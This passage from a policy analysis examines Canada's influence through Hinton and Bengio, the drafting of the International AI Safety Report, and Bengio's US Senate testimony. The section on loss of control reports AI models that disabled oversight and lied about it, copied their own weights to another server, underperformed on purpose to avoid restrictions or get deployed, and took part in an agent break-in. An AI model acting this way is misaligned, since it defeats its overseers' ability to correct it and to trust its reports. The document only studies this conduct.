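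Wyatt Tessari L'Allié has developed this complaint most fully. He founded AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit that has sent Ottawa policy proposals since 2022, and he shares the scientists' view of the danger. In *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (2025), he writes that Ottawa "has not yet responded to AGI development". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for systems that can match or outdo people in the real world. He thinks federal policy has dealt with the AI of a few years ago and put most of its effort into research and competitiveness.

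He credits the Carney government with creating an AI ministry, paying into the British alignment project and meeting scientists, and he notes that it adopted the top recommendations of his group's two earlier papers. He wants Canada to use its reputation to help reach a global agreement. He considers it an "ideal neutral broker" because it is stable, well regarded and unlikely to build AGI first.

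Tessari L'Allié made four requests to a committee of MPs on 26 January 2026 (House of Commons, 2026). He asked that cabinet treat AI as a crisis on the scale of COVID-19, that Canada lead global talks, that the government prepare the country for job losses and cyberattacks, and that public hearings be held nationwide. He said the talks should lay the groundwork for a treaty that the United States and China "might sign when the crisis hits". He asked for little new regulation at home. He compared AI to a bear cub and said that if legislators took five years to pass a law against scratches and bites, they would by then be facing a grizzly.

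Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, asked Tessari L'Allié how Parliament could avoid making policy out of fear, and suggested that deepfakes and chatbots that counsel suicide might have to come first. Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois instead asked why, if nobody understood these systems, governments shouldn't negotiate a global ban. Tessari L'Allié agreed that a deal could at least bring a pause. Another witness, the Université de Montréal professor David Krueger, said that Hinton's online lectures convinced him in 2012 that superintelligent AI might arrive within decades, and that he then went to study under Bengio, according to openparliament.ca.

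Most academic critics of AI for All start from different concerns. The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) collects their reactions from the day after the strategy's release. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta who holds a CIFAR research chair in AI, objected that the rules for AI were largely voluntary. Attard-Frost wrote that the abandoned AI and Data Act had many flaws but would at least have placed clear requirements on companies. Maroussia Lévesque, a former policy analyst at Canada's foreign ministry, wrote that Canada "took the wrong lesson" from that bill's failure and asked for clear rules on who is responsible when AI does harm. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian SHIELD Institute, a policy group, accused the government of treating governance as "the after care for adoption".

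None of these critics mentions Hinton or Bengio. They are worried about privacy, discrimination and workers, and would probably have objected to the same strategy if neither scientist had spoken up. Their evidence still supports part of the charge, since the scientists also want legal liability and mandatory disclosure, but it doesn't show that Ottawa used either scientist's reputation for its own benefit.

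The opposition parties were just as critical, but their concerns were no closer to the scientists'. The NDP leader, Avi Lewis, called the strategy "heavy on hype, but light on the right guardrails", and Don Davies, who leads the party in Parliament, said it left Canadians "dangerously exposed" (NDP, 2026). The deputy Conservative leader, Melissa Lantsman, complained of "hollow words from a podium" when Canadians had expected answers on safety, security and privacy (CFJC Today, *Quick Quotes*, 2026).

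### The warnings as a liability

Business leaders' complaints about the warnings date from the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Nicole Janssen, who runs the Edmonton company AltaML with her husband, told Snyder (2023, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*) that she gave the statement little thought at first "because I thought it was so outlandish". When she saw who had signed it, she posted a reply saying that "inciting fear around AI isn’t the solution", though she agreed that policymakers needed to do more. Mike Murchison, chief executive of the chatbot company Ada, argued that AI policy had to serve productivity as well as safety.

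That June both of them joined Hinton, Bengio and others at a roundtable with Chrystia Freeland, the deputy prime minister. Janssen said afterwards, "We’re all very closely aligned." In November Janssen told Brownell she was relieved that Canadian policymakers did not seem to be fixating on doomsday.

Patriquin (2025) spoke to several prominent people in Canadian AI over a few weeks for *They say Canada’s AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*, a column The Logic published on 15 December. They largely agreed that Canada has some of the best researchers in the world, but that Hinton and Bengio drown them out by using their platforms almost solely to preach existential danger. In their view, this has led to missed opportunities, slower use of AI at home and a reputation abroad "as a scold".

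Janssen made the strongest claim, arguing that scaremongering had left Canadians knowing too little about AI, that this had led to low adoption, and that Bengio and Hinton were most responsible for the negative story. She also credited them with drawing students to Canada and creating "an immense amount of talent". She was then serving with Bengio on the 11-member Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which ISED set up in 2019 and which still exists alongside Carney's new council.

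The other two people Patriquin quotes are milder. Benjamin Bergen, the outgoing president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for Canadian technology companies, said that anyone with "no optimism for the future" should not be working in technology. He agreed that Canada had missed big opportunities and concluded that it needed better strategies to own and commercialise its research, but the remarks Patriquin prints don't blame either scientist. Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, a non-profit based in San Francisco, said the two men's commitment was valued. But she was concerned that "there’s only so much oxygen" they can take up, and that others might need to lead on other aspects of innovation.

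Patriquin also accuses Bengio of exaggerating. In April 2023 he heard Bengio say that chatbots could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years. More than two years later, AI had done demonstrably awful things but had not caused a nuclear war or a genocide. Patriquin writes that comedians and columnists can get away with hyperbole, but a Turing Award winner who exaggerates harms his audience. He adds that, "coincidence or not", Canada came near the bottom of an international survey of AI training and literacy.

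Patriquin also acknowledges the other side's points. He writes that Bengio could have taken a Google salary but stayed in Montreal, to the city's "immeasurable benefit", and that social media companies have shown what happens when an industry releases a technology without guardrails. Hinton, who was not available for an interview, "may well be proven right", though Patriquin thinks his message makes a poor sales pitch for AI. The column ends by noting that Sam Ramadori, LawZero's chief executive, had overseen the sale of an AI company that January, and suggesting that there may be money in guardrails.

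Bengio told Patriquin that scientists have a duty to watch the trends in their fields, warn the public and policymakers of significant risks, and help find solutions, and that this duty matters more as the technology grows more powerful. He also answered Janssen on her own terms, saying that safety in advanced AI is "fundamentally synonymous with both trustworthiness and reliability" and that growth will not last without those two qualities. The government made a similar argument in AI for All, published six months later.

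The column's weakness is that nobody in it names a lost investor, a cancelled contract or a recruit who went elsewhere. In *The sound of silence*, a Digital Journal interview, Janssen gave other reasons why Canadian companies are slow to take up AI, including fear of disruption and, in some industries, a wish to protect profits. Sheldon Fernandez, who used to run the Canadian company DarwinAI, told The Walrus that only one of its dozen clients was Canadian, which he attributed to an extremely risk-averse business climate.

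Another version of the complaint is that fear of AI could lead to harmful rules. Amir Hajian of the Toronto company Arteria AI told Brownell in 2023 that strict safety regulation looked like a way for Big Tech "to build a moat around itself", because smaller firms could not afford to comply. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who also objects to estimating the probability of extinction, made a similar argument in September 2026. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said that AI development should slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive wanted Washington to loosen antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez called that request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them", The Canadian Press reported.

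That exchange helps Gomez's case more than Janssen's. It is harder to argue that two Canadian professors have given their country an unusual reputation for gloom when the American companies that sell the most powerful AI are asking for a slower pace.

### Influence that was never Canada's

The fourth view has no spokesman as clear as Janssen or Tessari L'Allié. The argument for it is based mostly on who asks Hinton and Bengio to speak, and why.

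On 3 February 2026 a peer told the British House of Lords that the second International AI Safety Report was coming out that day. The peer described it as the work of 100 experts from 30 countries, chaired by "one of the three so-called godfathers of AI" (Hansard, 2026), and asked whether two British institutes should convene experts to investigate how fast AI was advancing. Lord Leong, for the government, pointed to the work of Britain's AI Security Institute. Nobody in the exchange mentioned Canada. Champagne had counted Bengio's chairmanship as Canadian thought leadership, but the peers treated the report as a British project led by an eminent scientist.

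Bengio's independence also matters to his audience abroad. Thirty countries can accept a Canadian chairman more easily if he is not there to advance Canada's interests, so foreign officials would have reason to discount his views if Ottawa began directing what he said.

Solomon came close to accepting part of this in September 2026. Asked whether Canada would lead the push for Carney's technology stability board, he said these were not conversations "that one country is trying to take credit for". Tessari L'Allié would not accept it, because his plan depends on Canada using its standing openly and on its own behalf.

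The obvious difficulty is that Bengio has chosen to work with the Canadian state. He has accepted a place on Carney's council, and Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero had a letter of intent from the federal government by February 2026. ISED describes the council's job as giving "independent, practical advice". Whether Bengio can take federal money and stay independent depends on the terms, and accepting a grant or a council seat does not amount to taking instructions.

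### Where they disagree

People disagree about whose influence it is. Champagne and the peer in London were talking about the same report, and both could be right, since Canada can gain some credit from a project it doesn't run. It is harder to say whether Hinton's and Bengio's reputations have ever helped Canada's own officials get a better hearing.

Whether Ottawa followed the scientists' advice depends on which requests are counted. Ministers point to research money and the safety institute, while critics point to the lack of binding rules. The scientists asked for all of these, but binding rules are harder to grant. Research money pleases universities and meets little opposition. A law requiring companies to prove their systems safe before release would set Ottawa against American firms and, quite possibly, Washington. A government could therefore grant several of the requests while avoiding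 all the difficult ones.

Solomon says public money buys leadership and economic resilience, and Patriquin suspects it could buy a business. A harsher view is that it gives ministers something to say when they are asked about the risks. When an interviewer in Montreal asked Solomon whether AI poses an existential risk, he said "We take all the risks seriously" and pointed to the CAD 50 million that the new strategy gives the safety institute. Anyone who thinks the scientists' influence is their own will ask instead whether the money comes with conditions that would make Bengio less believable abroad.

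The last dispute is whether the warnings did harm, and here the business critics and the safety campaigners disagree less than they seem to. If Ottawa did set the warnings aside, any damage they did to the economy must have come through the public, investors or business customers, not federal policy. Janssen's position allows for this, since in 2023 she thought policymakers were staying level-headed and in 2025 she blamed what ordinary Canadians had come to believe. A person could agree with both her and Tessari L'Allié, and conclude that the warnings hurt Canada's economy without providing the protection they were meant to bring.

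## Who commissioned the International AI Safety Report, how it is written and what it finds

Champagne counted the International AI Safety Report as Canadian thought leadership, while the peers in London treated it as a British project. The report's rules and contributor lists settle much of that disagreement by showing who employs the staff, who picks the writers and who has the final say on the text.

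### A commission at the end of a summit

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. Twenty-nine governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration promising closer cooperation on AI safety. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*, reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, closed the event by announcing that Bengio would lead a "state-of-the-science" report on frontier AI. He had six months to write it.

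Bengio told Hemmadi the next day that governments "won't be able to regulate something that they don't master". He planned to summarise the research for them but make no recommendations, and to get help from specialists in AI, national security, biosafety, chemical weapons and the social sciences.

Britain's reasons for choosing Bengio have to be partly inferred. A web notice, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), describes him as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, and doesn't mention Canada. It probably helped that he worked for a university, when most of the leading AI developers were American or Chinese companies. He also co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. But by then he had campaigned on the dangers of AI, signing at least three public letters, so Britain was asking him to assess some of his own warnings.

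The model for the report was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has summarised climate science for governments since 1988. Countries with large resource industries have reportedly lobbied to weaken the IPCC's conclusions, and Bengio told Hemmadi he worried about similar pressure on the AI report. He thought the short timetable would leave less opportunity for it.

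### Who decides what goes in

The UK government published the ground rules on 1 February 2024, in its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). According to a government press release that day, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was visiting Bengio at Mila at the end of a three-day trip to Canada, during which she also met Champagne.

Under the report's rules, Bengio, as chair, sets the scope, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and has the final decision on the content, down to the wording. The UN and every country that attended the Bletchley summit may each nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, also have seats. The panel meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat are supposed to seek agreement among its members, but if they fail, he decides.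 A member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

No government can strike out a sentence of the International AI Safety Report. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them a stake in the result but also a chance to soften it. Britain's process is quicker and better protected from changes by governments, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily say that it never agreed to it.

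The rules also forbid policy recommendations and allow the writers to cite work that has not been peer reviewed, on the grounds that the field moves too fast to wait. According to the UK government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, the nominees also have the job of sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries.

Outside specialists read early drafts of each chapter. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a combined draft, and the writers adopt the comments they find convincing.

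Britain supplies most of the staff. Its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, houses the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. In January 2025, the UK government (2025) said it had agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they found "a suitable long-term international home" for it. Bengio has written that it was important to him that the British government agreed to complete independence for the scientists, and the rules support that independence, since officials can only advise him. But those officials also advise on who should write, collate the panel's comments and coordinate the edits that follow, so any British influence on the text would most likely come through that work.

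### What Canada puts in

The Canadian government's formal role is one seat on the panel, the same as Kenya's or Chile's. Mona Nemer, the federal government's chief science advisor, held the seat for the first edition and still held it in July 2025. Neither the rules nor the lists of contributors mention Canadian government funding, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute is not listed among the reviewers.

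Canadian institutions contribute much more to the report than the government does. Sören Mindermann of Mila was scientific lead for the first two editions, and his colleague Danielle Goldfarb was one of the writers. In the 2026 edition, Shalaleh Rismani of Mila was a core writer and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto was in the writing group. Hinton joined the senior advisers in January 2025 and stayed on for 2026. Cohere, Aidan Gomez's company, reviewed both full editions.

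Mila's part in the secretariat has also grown, from one person in May 2024 to two in January 2025 and five in February 2026. The British institute had eight people there in January 2025 and nine in February 2026. Since the federal AI strategy helps fund Mila, some Canadian public money may well have reached the report this way. If so, it did because Bengio brought his own institute with him, without Ottawa having to make a decision.

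### May 2024: a guarded first edition

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in time for the next AI summit, in Seoul. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Seventy-five experts contributed. Bengio kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest, and admitted that the short schedule had left many issues unaddressed or only briefly covered.

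The International AI Safety Report found no agreement on how fast AI would improve, and no technique that could give a quantitative guarantee of an advanced system's safety. It cited an estimate that today's AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones.

The report was restrained about loss of control, the danger at the centre of Bengio's own campaign. It defined this as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even after it becomes clear that they are causing harm. It found that the risk from existing systems "appears negligible". Experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought the scenario implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group saw a low-likelihood risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

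They also examined the argument that agents will seek power as a subgoal. Several mathematical models of idealised agents support it, but most of them give the agent a random goal, and real developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. They judged the support for power-seeking under more realistic conditions to be weak. Bengio had put the argument more strongly in his own essay a year earlier, and as chair he could have insisted on that version. The report's guarded wording is some evidence that he kept his advocacy separate from his role as chair.

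### January 2025: the evidence dilemma

The number of experts had risen to 96 by the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, could now comment as reviewers.

The computing power used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold each year. If that continued, some models would be trained with roughly 100 times as much computing power at the end of 2026 as the largest of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. In new experiments, an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access, and one company raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". Making such a weapon still required resources and expertise as well as a plan.

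This edition also introduced the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that had led Britain to commission it. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in AI's abilities may leave them unprepared. The kind of automatic rule that Hinton and Bengio had proposed in their joint 2023 paper is one way to ease the dilemma.

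The report's writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which beat a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many others had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note reminding readers that AI had improved since the text was finished.

The experts still broadly agreed that current systems could not escape control, but the writers now discussed the danger over the "next several years". The third group, which had seen a low likelihood in May, now saw a "modest" one. The edition does not explain the change. It may reflect tests of OpenAI's o1 model, which brought modest advances in several of the abilities an AI would need to undermine control.

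The International AI Safety Report's most useful finding for a minister was that, if progress turned out to be extremely rapid, nobody could rule out AI becoming capable enough for people to lose control of it within several years, but that this was unlikely if progress was slower. This shifted much of the dispute to the speed of progress, which people can measure.

### The late-2025 updates and the 2026 edition

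A yearly report proved too slow to keep up with AI, so the team released two shorter "Key Updates" in late 2025. In the first, published in October, Bengio (2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) wrote that significant changes in AI could now occur within months and sometimes weeks. It covered new training methods that let AI reason step by step and work by itself for longer, and their implications for biological risk, cyber security and human oversight. The second, published in November, covered safeguards.

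The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing, puts the edition at 220 pages and 1,451 references. The team narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise with the most capable AI, and dropped the earlier chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly because the UN was setting up its own scientific panel that could take the broader questions.

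*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and most of these plans were voluntary. The report covers evidence from before December 2025, so these figures were already dated by the time many officials read them.

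The chapter on loss of control had become much more concrete. It now set out three conditions that must all hold for control to be lost: the AI has abilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computers or permission to run code.

Most of the new evidence concerned the first condition. When researchers told a model to reach a goal "at all costs", it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about its actions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test, and raised the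 possibility of doing badly on purpose in order to be deployed.

On the second condition, Bengio and colleagues described how an AI can end up with a goal that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. Both examples are harmless, but in each the training appeared to have worked.

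The report still concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Agents still lost track of long tasks, failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles, and usually revealed their own misbehaviour. But according to the same chapter, models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, which would make a good result weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2024.

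The chapter's promising lines of research include the idea behind Scientist AI, which Bengio's own laboratory was already developing, and a suspicious reader might question its inclusion. The passage is two sentences long and the title page gives his LawZero affiliation, so it hardly amounts to advertising, but British officials did not have to consider this interest when they appointed him.

### How long the 2026 judgement lasted

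Seven months later, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further. The General Assembly had created the 40-member panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its first brief dealt with the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release about the brief, quotes Bengio as saying that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that people could not be assured of reliably controlling AI agents just because they had stopped this incident.

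Part of the difference between February and September comes from a change in definition. In February the term covered only cases in which regaining control was extremely costly or impossible. In September it covered any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, so an incident that people did stop can meet the second definition without meeting the first. The evidence of agents evading oversight had also changed. In February it came chiefly from laboratories, and by September it included a break-in at a real company.

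### What governments have done with it

Ministers from the countries hosting each summit have written forewords to the report. South Korea's science minister wrote one in May 2024, France's AI minister wrote one with her British counterpart in January 2025, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one in 2026. Vaishnaw used his to call for fair access to computing power and data, although the 2026 edition had dropped the chapter on the global gap in AI research.

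Australia has done more to circulate the report. Two web pages from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) and *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), present each edition to Australians and name the country's panel member and the Australian groups that reviewed the text. In Britain, the 2026 edition reached the House of Lords on the day it came out.

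The evidence dilemma has also appeared outside the report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a July 2026 warning from the UN panel that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio co-chairs that panel, so this is weak evidence that other people reached the same view independently.

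All these governments distributed, praised or quoted the report. It is harder to find one that changed a decision because of it. The report is not allowed to make recommendations, so any influence it has is hard to trace, since a minister who tightens a rule after reading it will cite the danger it describes rather than the report itself.

### Too alarmed, too technical, too cautious

The earliest objection came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, whose dissent appears at the back of the interim edition. He thought the report's general tone was "excessively negative" and feared readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted more on education, democracy and human rights.

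Bengio's team seems to have accepted the first point. In one of its key findings, the January 2025 report warns against fatalism and states that people's choices will determine AI's future. On the second point the team did the opposite, covering fewer social questions in the 2026 edition than in either earlier one. They argue that the narrower report complements the UN panel's work.

In March 2025, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* called the first full edition comprehensive and informative but criticised it for concentrating on technical ways of reducing risk. The essay draws on system safety, a tradition in safety engineering which holds that a reliable product can still be dangerous, because accidents also come from the organisations and settings in which people use it. The 2026 edition partly addresses this criticism. Its chapter on managing risk, which covered "technical approaches"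 in 2025, now has sections on institutional obstacles and on how societies can absorb shocks, and the edition includes the deployment setting among the three conditions for loss of control.

The record also supports the complaint that the report is too cautious. New results overtook the January 2025 edition before publication and much of the February 2026 edition within months. This is partly because the writers wait for published evidence and then set out the range of expert opinion. On loss of control, they describe optimists, pessimists and those in between without estimating how many experts are in each camp, so a minister learns that scientists disagree but not much about which way they lean. The key updates shorten the delay but still don't show how expert opinion is divided.

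The report is barred from making recommendations, though Bengio makes plenty of his own. He repeated his call for licensing to Hemmadi the day after his appointment, and *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* records that he took his warnings there in September 2026. The report includes none of this as advice. Without the ban, China, the United States and the European Union would hardly have put nominees on the same panel in 2025, and that made it worthwhile. The drawback is that the public tends to meet the report and the campaign in the same person, and not everyone will notice the disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent its chair's views.

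### The American absence

By 2026 the ban was no longer enough to keep the United States on the panel. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated members, including Canada, Britain, China and India, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. All of them were also on the January 2025 list, and only the United States has dropped off. It had a Commerce Department official on the panel for the first full edition and another on the list as late as July 2025.

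Bengio said that the Americans had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were simply withdrawing from international agreements. They had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

A government among the 29 names on the list has agreed to be associated with the exercise, but has not necessarily endorsed every finding. The 2026 edition states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. Even so, the US government's refusal to be associated with the exercise matters more than any name on the list, because most of the companies whose products the report assesses are American.

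### Whose influence it is

On this evidence the influence is largely Bengio's own, and he exercises it through a British institution. Britain proposed the report, appointed him, wrote the rules and provides most of the staff. The UK AI Safety Institute described the interim edition as one of its "products", alongside a software tool for testing models. Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, calls it a "U.K. government report", which overstates Britain's control, since Bengio has the final say.

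Canada gets some credit by association. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page puts "Canada" under Bengio's name, and PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) has a Montreal dateline, though it credits the British government with commissioning the report. Canada also has a better claim than most countries to have produced the people involved, since it funded Bengio's research for decades and its institutes supply writers and staff. That is a resource in Nye's sense, but soft power would require an outcome that Ottawa wanted and got, and a seat on an advisory panel doesn't provide one.

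New evidence could change this answer. Canada would count as a partner in the project if letters showed that Ottawa had proposed Bengio to the British or offered to pay for Mila's staff, if drafts showed that Nemer's comments had altered a finding, or if Canadian diplomats had used the report in a negotiation to win over a reluctant government. Proof that British officials had rewritten passages against Bengio's wishes would instead suggest that Britain had more control over the report. The report also still needs a permanent home. If Canada offered to host and pay for the secretariat, and the other governments accepted because they trusted a Canadian host, Canada's claim to be a partner would be hard to dispute.

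## Testimony and advice to foreign governments and the United Nations

The International AI Safety Report excludes Bengio's opinions about what governments should do, so he presents those himself. He has testified to the US Senate and twice briefed the UN Security Council. Hinton works mostly through interviews, letters and closed meetings, and appears never to have testified formally to a foreign legislature.

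### Bengio before the US Senate

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified before the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, called these a start but "unspecific and unenforceable". He wanted the hearing to help senators write real laws, according to the committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

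In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) argued that the harm an AI system can do depends on who has access to it, whether its goals match what people intend, how capable it is, and what it can do in the world, and that governments can act on each of these. He therefore asked for licences for people and companies working with highly capable AI, independent audits, a register of systems whose training used more than a set amount of computing power, and controls on what such systems can do over the internet. He also wanted a treaty and a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

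Two of his other proposals were more drastic. He thought governments should strictly regulate or ban highly advanced AI built with methods such as reinforcement learning until there was clear evidence it was safe. He also thought people should have to register in person for social media and email accounts, so that AI systems could not take over large numbers of them.

Because no rules would stop everyone, Bengio asked for research on defences against rogue AI, which he called "countermeasures". Non-profit laboratories in several countries would do this work under shared oversight. He told the senators not to leave the work to a single country, since a democracy with power over a superhuman AI might not remain democratic. He suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

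Bengio was less careful when Senator Blumenthal asked whether such defences were feasible. He said that, by his calculations, the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He didn't show the calculations, so the figure deserves little weight.

Blumenthal agreed with most of what he heard. All three witnesses nodded when he asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do. But he said of the pause in AI development that Bengio had publicly called for that March, "I don't think it's going to happen." The other senators often had different worries. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, Taiwanese chip factories and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for ChatGPT. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about musicians' livelihoods. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked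 voices and election videos, and Bengio told her that counterfeiting a person should carry penalties at least as heavy as counterfeiting money.

Bengio appeared as a professor and the head of Mila, and no Canadian official took part. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Mila was one of three federally funded AI centres in Canada, and Bengio mentioned "Canada, from which I come" when he listed allies with a concentration of AI talent. The next day, a press release from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, identified Bengio by his university and as one of the "godfathers of AI".

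Bengio's written testimony also recommended Canada's AI and Data Act as an example of law that can keep up with technology, because it would set broad objectives and leave the details to regulations that officials could revise. Recommending a Canadian bill to American lawmakers was close to what Nye meant by soft power, though there is no sign that Ottawa asked him to do it. He left the bill out of his opening statement to the senators, and Canada's Parliament never passed it.

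### What became of the request for licences

The transcript of the Senate hearing records that licensing was already on Chairman Blumenthal's list before Bengio spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed it to the same subcommittee in May, and Russell included it in July among the ideas the committee had already discussed. Bengio's support may have strengthened the case for licences, but he didn't introduce the idea.

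Blumenthal very probably took the idea of research on countermeasures from Bengio. He had read the witnesses' written testimony, and in his opening remarks he said that a new agency should invest in "countermeasures against the kind of autonomous, out-of-control scenarios" that worried him. Bengio had made this a main recommendation in his opening statement, in almost the same words, while Amodei and Russell had not. Later in the hearing Blumenthal asked all three whether the agency should develop such defences.

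In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for an AI law under which an independent body would license developers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, their next hearing, on 12 September, coincided with the formal introduction of their bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Bengio's testimony did not prompt that bill, because the senators had announced it weeks before he testified.

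None of this became law. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted in September 2026 that Congress had discussed AI for three years without passing a federal statute on it. The evidence therefore shows that Bengio influenced what one senator said, and perhaps what two senators proposed, but not that he influenced any company.

### Seats in London and New York

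Foreign officials soon wanted Bengio as a regular adviser as well as a witness. In August 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed him to a new Scientific Advisory Board, a small group of eminent scientists from several fields. In September Britain put him on the external advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce, a team with £100 million to study the risks of the most advanced models. Bengio had praised the taskforce in his Senate testimony as a good example of how governments could start. In November the British government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and Rishi Sunak asked Bengio to lead the international report.

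The UN board and the British taskforce each chose Bengio as an individual expert, and neither seat belonged to Canada. When he addressed a committee of Canadian MPs in early 2024, he described his appearances at the US Senate, the Bletchley summit, the UN board and the British taskforce as "international forums", and mentioned his work for the Canadian government separately. He was using his standing abroad to persuade Ottawa to pass the AI and Data Act quickly.

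Advisory boards seldom record who persuaded whom, so Bengio's effect on these two boards is hard to measure. The UN board did produce a brief on how countries could verify one another's compliance with AI agreements, and he later recommended it to the Security Council.

### California's SB 1047

Hinton and Bengio's advocacy came closest to producing a binding law in California. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than US$100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have made them legally liable if they broke the rules and a model caused a catastrophe. In August 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill, which they considered the minimum for effective regulation.

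Hinton and Bengio wrote in support of the California bill as academics, and Canada had no part in the matter. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who sat with Bengio on the UN board. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

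A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Hinton and Bengio had called for this kind of disclosure in 2023. But after the veto Newsom had appointed his own group of experts, including Li, and their report shaped the second bill. The letter helped keep the subject under discussion in Sacramento, but it would be a stretch to credit it with the law.

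### Meetings with Chinese scientists

In his Senate testimony, Bengio said that the United States should agree on basic safety rules with China "as the first interlocutor", but should develop countermeasures only with its allies and keep some of that research secret. This distinction helps to explain what he and Hinton have done about China.

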